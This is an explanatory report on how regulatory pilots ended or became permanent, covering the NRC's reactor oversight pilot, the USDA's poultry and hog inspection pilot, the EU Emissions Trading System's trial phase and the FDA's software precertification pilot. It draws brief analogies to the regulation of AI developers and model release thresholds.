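The new process was not solely to blame. According to the working notes, inspections under both the old and new programmes had missed one set of problems at the plant, and the regional office had considered Davis-Besse the best at finding and fixing its own problems. That opinion mattered more under the new process, which left companies to correct green findings themselves.

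The NRC set up a task force of staff who had not been involved in overseeing the plant. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two in November 2002, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC kept the Reactor Oversight Process.

### A second pilot, for one indicator

By then the NRC was also replacing the indicators that measured how often safety systems were out of service. The NRC's staff told an advisory committee in May 2002 that two years of use had exposed problems with them. The Federal Register (2004) lists several. The thresholds were mostly the same for every plant, even where a system mattered much more to safety at one than at another. A supporting system's failure could count against every system that depended on it. The indicators also left out reliability (how often equipment failed when needed) and dealt with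 breakdowns by estimating how long the equipment had been broken.

Those estimates could distort the result. Suppose a single-pump system fails a test 90 days after passing the last one, and the company assumes that it broke halfway between the two. That one failure adds 45 days of downtime, which is 4.1 percent of the 36 months the indicator covered and just over the 4 percent limit for one such system in the 1999 plan.

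The replacement, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, adds a score for the time equipment is out of service to a score for its unreliability, and weights both by how much the equipment matters to safety at that plant. The NRC tried it for twelve months at 20 reactors, starting in summer 2002, while the old indicators remained in use. Five of those reactors had also taken part in the 1999 pilot.

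This trial addressed a much narrower question than the first, so it was easier to answer. The NRC could compare the two measures at the same plants, and its *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* reports that the NRC improved the method during the trial. The NRC agreed in August 2004 to go ahead with the index. In October, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2004), a group of experts who advise the commissioners, judged it "substantially superior" to the old indicators.

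The original indicators had been in national use for two years when the trial of their replacement began, and for more than four when the NRC agreed to adopt it. Like the original indicators, the replacement index measured the condition of the systems that respond to an accident, so a corroding vessel lid would not have changed its score.

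## The US meat and poultry inspection pilot

The nuclear regulator wrote down its success criteria before its 1999 pilot and ended the trial after six months. The US Department of Agriculture set no end date when it began testing a new way to inspect slaughterhouses in 1998, and it chose its performance standards only after measuring the participating plants. The pilot lasted 16 years for chickens and turkeys and 21 years for hogs. Both trials ended when the department turned the new system into a rule, although government auditors had twice criticised the evidence.

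Federal law requires government inspectors to examine every carcass. At a typical chicken plant in the late 1990s, three inspectors stood at fixed points along a line that carried about 91 birds a minute. They checked the birds by sight, touch and smell for disease, bruises and faeces. But nobody can see or smell Salmonella, and the US Department of Agriculture wanted its inspectors to spend more time on the hazards that make people ill.

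In the pilot, called the HACCP-based Inspection Models Project, plant employees took over sorting carcasses. (HACCP, or Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, is a method in which a company works out where contamination is likely and controls it there.) One government inspector looked at every chicken near the end of the line. Another moved around the plant and closely checked 80 birds per line on each shift, up from 20. Lines could also run faster. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) at first set no speed limit for pilot plants, then capped chicken lines at 175 birds a minute, or about a third of a second per bird for the inspector.

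FSIS originally planned to take inspectors off fixed positions altogether. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 an appeals court ruled that the government could not delegate inspection to plant employees. FSIS then put one inspector back on each chicken line and three on each hog line. The contractor measuring the results had to collect new data because FSIS had changed the system under test.

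### A baseline but no comparison group

All the plants volunteered. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2001), 16 chicken, five turkey and five hog plants completed the first stage. Before the plants switched, veterinarians from the contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, examined about 2,000 carcasses at each chicken plant that had already passed inspection and recorded what the inspectors had missed.

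FSIS ranked the 16 chicken plants on each kind of defect and generally took the twelfth-best result as its standard, so a quarter of the plants would have to improve. This allowed up to 80 percent of carcasses to have feathers or similar defects. The twelfth-best figure for visible faeces was 1.5 percent, but FSIS set that standard at zero, as its regulations already required.

Five chicken plants, two hog plants and all five turkey plants then dropped out. The table gives GAO's comparison of the other 11 chicken plants before and after the switch.

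| Measure | Plants that did better | No change | Plants that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Generic *E. coli* | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Signs of blood infection | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Visible faeces | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Animal diseases | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bruises and sores | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Digestive contents | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Feathers and oil glands | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Digestive tract tissue | 4 | 1 | 6 |

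No plant got worse on visible faeces, but five got worse on Salmonella, and more than half let through more of the last three defects. Any improvement may have come from the washes, brushes or antimicrobial rinses that most plants had added since the baseline. The bacterial results were also hard to interpret because the contractor took samples for only six weeks at a time, and Salmonella varies with the season.

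A comparison group would have helped. FSIS thought it unfair to keep some volunteers on the old system, but it could have continued measuring the five chicken plants that dropped out. The managers of two large plants also offered to run half their lines under each system. This would probably have been the project's best test, since both halves would have had the same management and season. FSIS refused because it thought two systems in one plant would be too difficult to maintain, and both plants withdrew.

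Australia, which was testing a similar system, compared three pilot plants with three traditional ones. It also required about 600 hours of training for the employees who replaced inspectors. FSIS required none, and managers at the American pilot plants told GAO that they gave between 4 and 80 hours of classroom training.

Violation counts were also inconclusive. Citations for faecal contamination rose sharply at several plants, and one plant received 469 in ten months. FSIS replied that its inspectors were checking four times as many carcasses, and that short-staffed inspectors had not always finished their checks under the old system. At one plant, however, citations rose more than twentyfold, at least five times as much as the planned increase in checks would explain. At others they did not double, which suggests fewer faults per check.

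GAO also surveyed the inspectors and veterinarians at the pilot plants. About 70 percent thought the new system was at least as good for safety as the old one, but 59 percent thought the lines ran too fast to ensure safety. Most of the inspectors had received promotions, which may have made them more favourable to the project.

### The evaluations

GAO reviewed the pilot again twelve years later, after FSIS had proposed a poultry rule based partly on it. The table combines figures from GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) with the dates of the final rules.

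| | Chickens | Turkeys | Hogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot plants, July 2013 | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| All US plants, 2012 | 239 | 96 | 608 |
| FSIS's evaluation by August 2013 | Report completed in 2011 | None, and none planned | Draft |
| Final rule | 2014 | 2014 | 2019 |

For chickens, FSIS had compared 20 pilot plants with 64 similar ones and concluded that the new system was at least as safe. Salmonella was significantly less common at the pilot plants from 2006 to 2008, but not in the last two years that FSIS analysed. FSIS had not sampled the same plants each year and could not tell GAO how many plants each year's figures covered. It also had more than a decade of records on carcass defects but used only those from two short periods, because the rest were on paper forms at the plants.

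FSIS did not evaluate the turkey pilot because five plants were too few, yet it cited its experience at those plants when it proposed a rule for turkeys. Officials argued that the chicken results would apply to turkeys because the slaughter processes are similar. But FSIS tests a chicken for bacteria by rinsing the whole carcass and a turkey by wiping parts of it with a sponge, and it had acknowledged that the method affects the result. The department pointed to a separate risk assessment with Salmonella data from 65 turkey plants, but that assessment examined how often inspectors carried out certain checks, not whether employees sort carcasses as well as inspectors do.

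The hog pilot had the weakest evidence. The department's inspector general reported in May 2013 that FSIS had not critically assessed whether the pilot had improved food safety at each plant. Three of the ten hog plants with the most citations were in the pilot, and Meat+Poultry reports that one of them had the most of all, nearly 50 percent more than the next plant. Closer checking or plant size may explain some of the excess. The inspector general recommended finding out what measurable improvement the pilot had achieved and whether it was suitable as a permanent programme, according to The Pig Site's *Tougher Action Urged against Plants Repeating Violations* (2013).

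Traditional inspection was an undemanding standard. beSpacific's *Food Safety and Inspection Service* quotes the audit's finding that at 8 of 30 hog plants, inspectors did not always examine organs properly or did not act against violations. A new system could be "at least equivalent" to traditional inspection and still miss many problems.

The department agreed to disclose the limits of its poultry evidence and to collect better data on hogs, but it kept the poultry rule. In Government Executive's *USDA* (2013), Alfred Almanza, the head of FSIS, replied that faeces appeared about half as often at pilot plants as at other plants, and that the pilot plants' Salmonella rate was 20 percent lower. He also said the new system would prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year, although the low end of the 2012 proposal's estimate was 1,540.

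Almanza's figures make it unlikely that the new system was much worse than the old one at the plants that used it. But plants that volunteered may already have been cleaner, so the figures do not show that the new system improved cleanliness.

### Two rules and a court case

FSIS had proposed letting every chicken plant that adopted the new system run at 175 birds a minute. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) explains that, after public comments, the agency decided to see first how more plants coped with the new system. The final rule of August 2014 set the limit at 140, but FSIS gave the 20 pilot plants waivers to keep running at up to 175. In 2018 it invited other chicken plants to apply for the same waiver.

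FSIS published the hog rule, *Modernization of Swine Slaughter Inspection* (2019), in October 2019. In it, the agency stated that it had demonstrated protection "at least equivalent to the existing inspection system". The rule also abolished the speed limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for plants that adopted the new system, although the pilot had barely tested faster speeds. In 2013, the five pilot plants averaged 1,099 hogs an hour, just under the old limit, and the fastest ran at 1,295, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026).

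The rule also made later comparisons harder. According to the Safe Food Coalition's *SFC Comments on Swine Line Speed rule* (2026), it replaced the Salmonella standards for hog carcasses with tests chosen by each plant. FSIS had already stopped its routine Salmonella testing of hogs because it found too few positive samples to justify the cost.

In March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the rule's removal of the limit on hog line speeds, because FSIS had asked for public comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The court did not decide whether faster lines injure workers. It left the rest of the rule in force, so plant employees continued to sort carcasses.

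In February 2026 FSIS proposed to remove the hog limit again and to let all chicken plants under the new system run at 175 birds a minute. It also proposed to raise the turkey limit from 55 to 60 birds a minute, citing data from the one turkey plant with a waiver. The comment period closed in April.

A separate rule that took effect on July 20 ended the requirement to feel the organs of slaughtered hogs and cut into certain lymph nodes, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors*. In 2013, a critic in HuffPost quoted the inspector general's warning that some signs of disease can be found only by hand, and said hand inspection was required at every hog plant but one. FSIS now considers hand inspection unnecessary, partly because inspectors condemn few hogs.

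### Contamination and injuries

The later evidence on contamination is mostly reassuring. An FSIS-commissioned study of 97 chicken plants in 2018 and 2019 found no significant increase in Salmonella at plants with speed waivers. But a plant needed a good Salmonella record to get a waiver, and the 2026 proposal would raise the speed limit for plants that might not have qualified.

Six hog plants received waivers in 2022 to process up to 1,450 hogs an hour. They found Salmonella in 1.63 percent of samples, almost the same as the 1.66 percent in a national survey from 2010 and 2011. Inspectors found general sanitation faults in 0.73 percent of checks at these plants, compared with 5.86 percent at large traditional plants. Faster lines are unlikely to reduce faults that much, so most of this gap probably comes from differences between the plants or in how inspectors checked them. Well-run plants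 can apparently speed up without a detectable rise in contamination, but nobody has shown that employee sorting itself makes meat safer.

The original pilot offers almost no evidence on injuries because its performance measures all concerned carcasses. In June 2020 the inspector general reviewed the worker-safety analysis behind the hog rule. USDA OIG's *FSIS Rulemaking Process for the Proposed Rule* recommends that FSIS check that its proposals are transparent about their data sources and tell the public what period its analysis actually covered.

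FSIS made worker data a condition of the hog waivers after the court ruling, but the first data were too limited to use. Researchers then studied 574 workers at the six plants between July 2024 and January 2025. At five plants, faster lines either reduced the risk of muscle and joint disorders or made no difference, and at the sixth they increased it. In a similar study of chicken plants, 40 percent of workers reported work-related pain, but workers at faster plants did not report it more often.

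In both studies, risk depended more on how many pieces each worker handled per minute than on line speed. Suppose six workers share a task at 1,106 hogs an hour, or about 184 hogs each. At 1,450 an hour, eight workers would handle about 181 each, but the original six would handle about 242. Faster lines can therefore be safe for workers if the company hires enough people.

FSIS says it has no authority to require that. Its 2026 proposals would also drop the annual statement in which plants confirm that they monitor working conditions. The workplace safety regulator would still enforce its own rules, but plants could raise line speeds without matching the staffing in the studies. The six hog plants may also have been better employers than most, since plants with a workplace safety citation in the previous three years could not take part.

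### Why the pilot became permanent

In 1999 FSIS and the inspectors' union agreed that the pilot for each species would end when FSIS published a final rule for it. They set no deadline for FSIS to decide, and specified no result that would return the plants to traditional inspection. The agreement also limited the pilot to 20 chicken, five turkey and five hog plants. FSIS could therefore continue the turkey pilot for as long as it liked, but the five-plant limit kept the pilot too small for FSIS to consider it worth evaluating.

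The pilot's aim also shifted, and it is very hard for a pilot to fail if its aim can change after the results come in. In 1997 the department wanted to use its inspectors more effectively, but by 2013 it told GAO that its thinking had moved towards public health. When the auditors asked for documents defining the pilot's purpose, officials could only refer them to published notices. FSIS could hardly judge the hog pilot by its original aim either, because it had not collected the total costs or data on changes in inspector numbers.

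To join the pilot, poultry plants had to install a new inspection station at the end of the line, and some also hired staff, bought equipment and expanded their buildings. Returning to the old system would have wasted some of that money and slowed their lines. FSIS justified the 2014 waivers by the pilot plants' safety record, but the waivers also spared the companies these losses. An AI developer excused from a long pre-release test during a trial would likewise plan its launches around the shorter wait and resist having the test reinstated.

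The department had its own reasons to continue, since the early pilot plants needed 22 percent fewer inspectors on the slaughter floor. The industry's stake is much larger. FSIS's middle estimate of the benefits from removing the hog limit is $263 million a year, nearly all of it to companies. The Meat Institute, a trade group, welcomed the 2026 proposals in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* as "long overdue regulatory certainty" that would let its members invest.

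FSIS may waive its rules to let plants experiment, but only "for limited periods". It stopped accepting new requests for chicken waivers in March 2020 because it expected to have enough data. The existing waivers continued, partly because a union lawsuit led to the worker study. By 2024, plants with waivers produced a third of the country's young chickens.

The hog waivers were part of what FSIS called a "Time-Limited Trial". They were due to expire on January 15, 2025, a few days after the worker study came out. FSIS extended them first to May, and then until it finishes writing the new rule, for which it has set no deadline.

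## The European carbon market's trial period

The European Union also started its carbon market with a trial, but unlike the slaughterhouse pilot, this one had a fixed end date. The first phase of the EU Emissions Trading System ran from January 2005 to December 2007, and a second phase with new limits followed immediately. The trial gave Europe a working system for measuring emissions, and it revealed that governments had set their limits using poor data. It also began the practice of giving companies free allowances, which the EU has still not ended.

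In emissions trading, a government caps the carbon dioxide that a group of companies may emit and issues one allowance for each tonne under the cap. Each company must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and it can buy more from companies that have some to spare. Suppose two plants would each emit 100 tonnes, and each receives 90 allowances. One can cut its emissions for €10 a tonne and the other for €40. If allowances trade at €25, the first plant will cut 20 tonnes and sell 10 allowances to the second, which cuts nothing. Emissions fall by 20 tonnes at a cost of €200, whereas the same reduction would have cost €500 if each plant had cut 10 tonnes. To reduce emissions, the cap must be lower than what the companies would otherwise emit. If each plant had received 100 allowances, neither would have needed to cut anything, and the allowances would have been worthless.

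By 2008 the system covered more than 11,500 facilities in 27 countries, accounting for about 45 percent of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Participation was compulsory, so the results did not depend on volunteers. But no similar plants stayed outside the system for comparison, which later made its effect on emissions hard to estimate.

### Caps based on companies' own figures

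During the trial, each government decided how many allowances to issue and which companies got them, subject to approval by the European Commission. To do this well, governments needed to know how much the covered plants had been emitting, but nobody had collected those figures before because there had been no reason to.

*Over-Allocation or Abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes how governments filled the gap in 2004 by asking companies for recent emissions data. Reporting was mostly voluntary and done under severe time pressure. Companies knew that their allowances would depend on their answers, so they had a reason to choose the higher figure when in doubt. Officials cross-checked the data where they could. Countries averaged emissions over different periods, from two to six years, and Britain let some low figures be left out.

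The Commission made several governments reduce their planned totals by a combined 290 million allowances over the three years. That is about 97 million a year, more than the surplus in 2005. Without these cuts, the surplus could have been about twice as large.

### Four days in April 2006

During the trial, companies had to report their emissions each year and have an outside verifier check the figures. The first verified results came out in spring 2006. Until then, traders knew how many allowances existed but could only guess how many the companies would need. In early 2006 the price passed €30 a tonne, and some energy-intensive industries wanted the EU to scrap the system. On April 21, a trade publication ran an editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low".

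Four days later, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7 and 15 percent less than their allowances permitted. Belgium's Walloon region and France also reported surpluses, and Spain's shortage was smaller than expected. The table combines Ellerman and Buchner's prices with a later figure from Ifri, a French research institute.

| Date | Price per tonne |
|---|---|
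| April 24, 2006 | €29.20 |
| April 28, 2006 | €13.35 |
| Mid-May to late September 2006 | About €15 |
| Early 2007 | Below €0.20 |

The full data, which the Commission published on May 15, showed that the market as a whole had a surplus. The figures here are for selected countries, in millions of tonnes, as updated that October.

| | Allowances, 2005 | Verified emissions, 2005 | Surplus or shortage |
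|---|---|---|---|
| All countries with data | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +81.3 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +20.9 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +30.1 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −36.4 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −10.8 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +19.1 |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +6.9 |

The overall surplus was 3.9 percent of the allowances issued to plants. When Ellerman and Buchner (2008) extended their analysis in *Over-allocation or abatement*, they found a surplus of about 3 percent for 2005 and 2006 together. A small surplus was enough to make the price collapse, because an allowance is worth little once everyone can see there will be more than enough.

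The collapse was embarrassing but also a sign that the measurement system worked. Governments now had verified emissions figures about twenty months before the second phase began, so they no longer had to base its caps on companies' estimates. A Commission official quoted in IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) said the first annual cycle had given officials "a much better fact-based platform". By the end of October 2006, however, the central register still had data from only 88 percent of the plants, and delays in setting up registries in Eastern Europe had made it harder for companies there to trade.

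### How much of the surplus came from real cuts

A company may have had a spare allowance because the government gave it more than it would ever have needed, which economists call over-allocation, or because it cut its emissions so that it could sell the allowance. Critics took the surplus as proof of over-allocation, but Ellerman and Buchner thought both had happened.

They argued that "over-allocation" should mean issuing more allowances than companies would have needed without the market. Many critics used the word more loosely, for any cap they considered too easy to meet.

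To find the most likely cases of over-allocation, Ellerman and Buchner divided each country's net surplus by the total surplus of the plants that had allowances left over. The ratio is low when some plants' shortages largely cancel out other plants' surpluses. It was about 0.45 in Germany and almost exactly 1 in Lithuania, where only three of 100 plants were short. A ratio that high is hard to explain unless the government issued too many allowances. Countries with ratios above 0.6 had a combined surplus of about 100 million allowances. This was the upper estimate of over-allocation, since some of the surplus may have come from plants that cut their emissions or had an unusually quiet year.

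Estimating the cuts was harder, because it required estimating what companies would have emitted without the market. Ellerman and Buchner started with the 2,078 million tonnes that companies had reported emitting for the years around 2002. Using each country's economic growth and its recent trend in emissions per unit of output, they estimated that emissions would have risen by 3.5 percent by 2005, to 2,150 million tonnes. Actual emissions were 2,007 million tonnes, so the implied cut was about 143 million tonnes, or nearly 7 percent.

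But the starting figure came from the same hurried survey that governments had used to set the caps. If companies had overstated their past emissions, the real cut was smaller than it appeared. The table shows the effect in millions of tonnes. The first and last rows follow Ellerman and Buchner's calculations, and the middle row is halfway between them.

| How far the reported past emissions were too high | Emissions without the market | Allowances compared with that level | Cut in emissions |
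|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2,150 | 62 below | 143 |
| By about 3 percent | 2,082 | 6 above | 75 |
| By about 6 percent | 2,014 | 74 above | 7 |

The surplus is 81 million in every row. In the first row, the cap was below what companies would have emitted, and the whole surplus came from real cuts. In the last row, almost all of it came from over-allocation. A modest error in the survey could therefore reverse the conclusion.

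Ellerman and Buchner doubted that companies had exaggerated their earlier emissions by as much as 6 percent on average. They concluded that the cut in 2005 was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes. They considered a figure near the middle row reasonable but admitted that it was arbitrary. They still thought it unlikely that companies had made no cuts, because companies were paying a substantial price for emissions in 2005. Emissions were also below the reported earlier level, even after a plausible allowance for exaggeration, although output had grown.

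A later study of all three years, *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009), used historical industrial emissions to estimate statistically what each country would have emitted without the market. It also found both over-allocation and real cuts, though in some cases emissions were higher than estimated. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the trial reduced emissions, but the size of the cuts remains uncertain. Most of the cuts probably came in the first half of the trial, since an allowance price of less than 20 cents gave companies almost no reason to reduce emissions in 2007.

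A year of verified measurement before trading began would have settled much of this dispute and improved the caps. The American meat inspectors at least had data on each chicken plant from before the switch. But the EU would have had to start trading a year later, and companies that expected their allowances to depend on that year's emissions would have had a reason to emit more.

### Allowances that expired

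Within the trial, companies could save spare allowances for a later year or borrow from the next year's allocation. Italian companies covered 18 percent of their 2005 shortfall by borrowing. But companies could not carry allowances from the trial into 2008.

This rule existed because EU countries had to meet emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, from 2008 to 2012. Every allowance carried over from the trial would have let a company emit an extra tonne during those years, and its government would have had to make up for it elsewhere. Governments would have been relying on caps they had set before they knew how much companies emitted.

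The ban on carrying allowances into the second phase also explains why the price fell almost to zero. Suppose a steelmaker had 10,000 spare allowances at the end of 2007. At 20 cents each they were worth €2,000, and they were worth nothing once the company had accounted for that year's emissions. If the company could have kept them for 2008, when the price might have been €20, they would have been worth €200,000, and the 2007 price could not have fallen so far. But the second phase would then have started with permits for an extra 10,000 tonnes of emissions. C2ES (2009), an American climate policy organisation, also attributes the 2007 price collapse to the ban.

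Because allowances expired at the end of the trial, companies that had cut emissions early and saved their spare allowances lost them, and for most of the trial's last year the market gave companies no useful incentive to reduce emissions. Ifri considered this the system's most serious problem, although its first lesson from the trial was "Do not demand perfection from a prototype." Expiry was still worthwhile for a trial, because some governments had issued too many allowances and the consequences ended with the trial, without anyone having to negotiate a correction.

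A trial of AI safety thresholds could use the same approach. Suppose a regulator let Heron's company release the model because it had scored below a provisional mark. The permission could expire when the trial ended, so that the company had to test Heron again under the final rule. Otherwise, if the provisional mark were too high, dangerous models approved during the trial would stay in use for years. Withdrawing a model that customers depend on is much harder than cancelling an allowance, so the company would need to know the expiry date before releasing Heron.

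### A surplus that lasted

In the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, companies could keep their unused allowances for later. This made sense for a permanent market, because it rewarded early cuts and prevented another collapse at the end of the period. It also meant that any surplus would carry over into the next phase.

Governments had set the second phase's caps before the global financial crisis. Factories produced less during the crisis and needed fewer allowances, but the supply did not shrink to match. By January 2013 the surplus had reached 2.1 billion allowances, according to the environmental group EDF (2015). That was more than the covered plants' total emissions in 2005. None of the surplus came from the trial, because the trial's spare allowances had expired.

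The third phase, from 2013 to 2020, corrected some of the original design. The EU replaced the national caps with a single cap, eight years after the trial began. Auctions became the standard way of issuing allowances, and governments auctioned 57 percent of them, according to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank. These changes did not remove the surplus allowances that companies already held.

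The EU created the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019, to correct surpluses and shortages of allowances. If companies hold too many spare allowances, the reserve withholds some from upcoming auctions, and if they hold too few, it releases some. It currently withholds 24 percent of the surplus each year, so a surplus of 2.1 billion allowances would reduce the first year's auctions by about 500 million. If nothing else changed, the surplus would halve in about two and a half years. In July 2026 the Commission proposed lowering the rate to 12 percent from 2028, and at that rate the surplus would take about five and a half years to halve.

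Since 2023 the EU has also permanently cancelled allowances that build up in the reserve. *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts the total at more than 3 billion. Under a provisional deal reached in October 2026, the EU would cancel allowances only when the reserve held more than 700 million, up from 400 million.

Dwyer (2026) notes in *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief guide to the 2026 reforms, that the carbon price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. The reserve was one of several causes, along with tighter climate targets and higher energy prices. Even so, the EU took six years from the start of the third phase to put the reserve into operation, whereas the trial's surplus had disappeared on a date set in advance.

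### Free allowances in 2026

Governments issued nearly all of the trial's allowances for free, and the rule that made those allowances expire did not apply to the practice of giving them away. The European Parliament and environmental groups had wanted more auctions, but the system could not have won enough support without free allowances. Free allocation was therefore a political compromise, and the trial did not compare it with auctioning.

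Companies that receive free allowances still have an incentive to cut emissions, because they can sell the allowances they do not use. But free allocation also transfers a great deal of money to them. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) estimates the value of free allowances since 2013 at around €255 billion, compared with more than €270 billion in revenue from the system. Recipients plan around this benefit and have good reason to defend it.

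About 43 percent of allowances are still free. The share is higher for industry, since power companies generally have to buy theirs. A plant's allocation depends on a benchmark derived from the most efficient 10 percent of producers in its sector. Under the benchmarks for 2026 to 2030, free allowances would cover about 75 percent of companies' emissions, according to EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions*.

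The main argument for keeping free allowances is that companies might otherwise move production to countries with looser climate rules. In 2026, the EU started phasing in a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports to deal with this risk. As the charge rose, free allowances for the industries it protected were due to fall to zero by 2034.

In July 2026 the Commission proposed moving that date to 2038, 31 years after the trial ended. Other industries facing foreign competition could also receive free allowances until then. Greg Van Elsen of CAN Europe, a network of environmental groups, told Carbon Brief that free allowances "were never meant to become a permanent subsidy".

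The risk of companies moving abroad is a reason for caution, and free allowances have not stopped the market from working. Emissions in the sectors it covers have fallen by more than half since 2005. But the EU created the import charge to replace free allowances, and it proposed the delay in the year the charge began, too early to know much about how well the charge protected industry. The delay therefore looks more like an entrenched default than a response to evidence. The compute threshold for AI has also outlived its provisional purpose, but no industry receives billions of euros a year from it, as some do from free allowances.

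The Commission wants companies to do more in return for their free allowances. From 2031, they would have to invest an amount equal to the allowances' value in cutting emissions within the EU. The Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) points out that a company would receive 80 percent of its allowances once officials had approved its plan, and would generally keep them even if it never made the investment. It would risk only the remaining 20 percent, which depends on verified results. For the first five-year period, the decision on that 20 percent might not come until 2037.

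Governments disagreed even about these conditions. *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026) reported in July that the conditions were becoming the biggest source of friction between member states. In June those states had approved the new benchmarks only after the Commission promised industry more free allowances. *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that negotiators provisionally agreed in November on a buffer of about 121 million free allowances for 2026 to 2030.

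The later end date is not yet law. On December 7, Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still divided over how quickly industries should have to pay for their emissions.

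## The FDA's software precertification pilot and legal limits on trials

From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a new way to regulate medical software. It concluded at the end of the pilot that it could not adopt the approach without new powers from Congress. By contrast, the law behind Europe's carbon trial also provided for the phase that followed it.

The FDA normally reviews medical devices one product at a time. This suits hardware, which manufacturers modify every few months or years, better than software, which developers may change every few weeks. Under precertification, the FDA would evaluate the company first, and a company with good development practices would then face a lighter review of each product, or none. This approach is based on the assumption that a company with sound procedures will make safe products. California's frontier AI law, which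 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, is based on a similar assumption.

### Nine companies and a four-day visit

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working model for the pilot, lists five principles a company would have to meet: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". Companies would choose their own performance measures and decide which business unit the FDA should appraise. One example the agency gave was the ratio of positive to negative sentiment after a new feature. This measure could reveal a confusing design, but a friendly app might score well even if it gave patients bad advice.

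The working model proposed two levels of precertification.

| Level | Who would qualify | What they could sell without prior review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies that met all five principles but had a limited track record | Certain lower-risk software |
| 2 | Companies that met all five principles and had a proven track record | Certain lower-risk and moderate-risk software |

*Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot* (Brennan, 2017) reports that there were 103 applicants. The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It wanted a range of sizes and products, but it also considered each company's record of quality, which made it hard to learn whether an appraisal would detect a badly run company.

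The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Other companies later volunteered as test cases.

Before each appraisal, the FDA and the company agreed on which products and teams to examine. A group of FDA staff with expertise in software, clinical questions, product review, compliance and business operations then spent three or four days with the company. They met the people who built the products and asked for evidence that the company's processes worked and that managers used the results to make decisions. The FDA described the visits as collaborative and did not treat them as audits. During the pandemic it moved much of the work online and found this a workable substitute.

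### Two tests against ordinary review

In a test plan with the same title as the working model, the FDA set out two ways to compare precertification with ordinary review.

The first test used old applications. Staff removed the material that a company appraisal would in theory have covered and added a mock appraisal summary. Experienced reviewers then judged whether they could have made a decision from the edited application. In a mid-year update, the FDA (2019) reported that the reviewers generally thought they could. But staff had based the mock summary on visits to the pilot companies and on public comments, not on a real appraisal of each applicant. The FDA also did not report whether the reviewers would have reached the same decisions as the original reviews.

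The second test ran the new process alongside the ordinary review of new products. A company filed its normal application, and FDA staff made a shorter version by hiding the parts that the appraisal was supposed to replace. A separate team reviewed the shorter version and could ask to see a hidden part if needed. The FDA still based its official decision on an ordinary review of the full application, so a mistake in the experiment could not put an unsafe product on the market.

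Reviewers' requests to see hidden parts were potentially the most useful data in the pilot. Suppose reviewers of 20 products asked for the cybersecurity section in 17 cases but the version-control records in only one. The FDA could then keep cybersecurity in the lighter review and leave version control to the appraisal. But the FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that, in the actual pilot, the information reviewers needed to match ordinary review varied, and that the agency was still looking for the reasons.

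For the next round, the FDA planned to use products it had already authorised. This would have provided more cases and could have revealed false alarms, but not misses, because ordinary review had rejected none of these products.

The test plan also didn't specify any result that would count as failure. The FDA would consider the model confirmed "when the program framework remains static over multiple premarket submissions". A framework may stop changing because it works, or because the cases are too similar to expose its faults. The nuclear regulator's 1999 pilot had twenty criteria that were imperfect but possible to fail, and it failed four of them.

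### The final report

*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) was more critical than the FDA's 2019 mid-year update, which said that the test on old applications had achieved its objectives. In the later report, the agency wrote that high-level appraisal summaries had "prompted more questions than they answered", particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. It concluded that reviewers needed either a simple statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report.

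The FDA set no criteria before the early appraisals because it did not want to restrict the design too soon, so the findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency collected 250 performance indicators and metrics from the companies and other sources, and sorted the common ones into nine groups, such as complaints, defects and security. But it did not show that companies with better figures made safer software. The 2019 plan treated the link between a good organisation and a good product as something to test, but the final report lists it among the pilot's premises.

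The report's most useful finding was that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that the FDA could not yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The exemptions in the working model were therefore premature. By analogy, a regulator might examine an AI developer's testing methods once a year, but it would still need to see the results for each new model.

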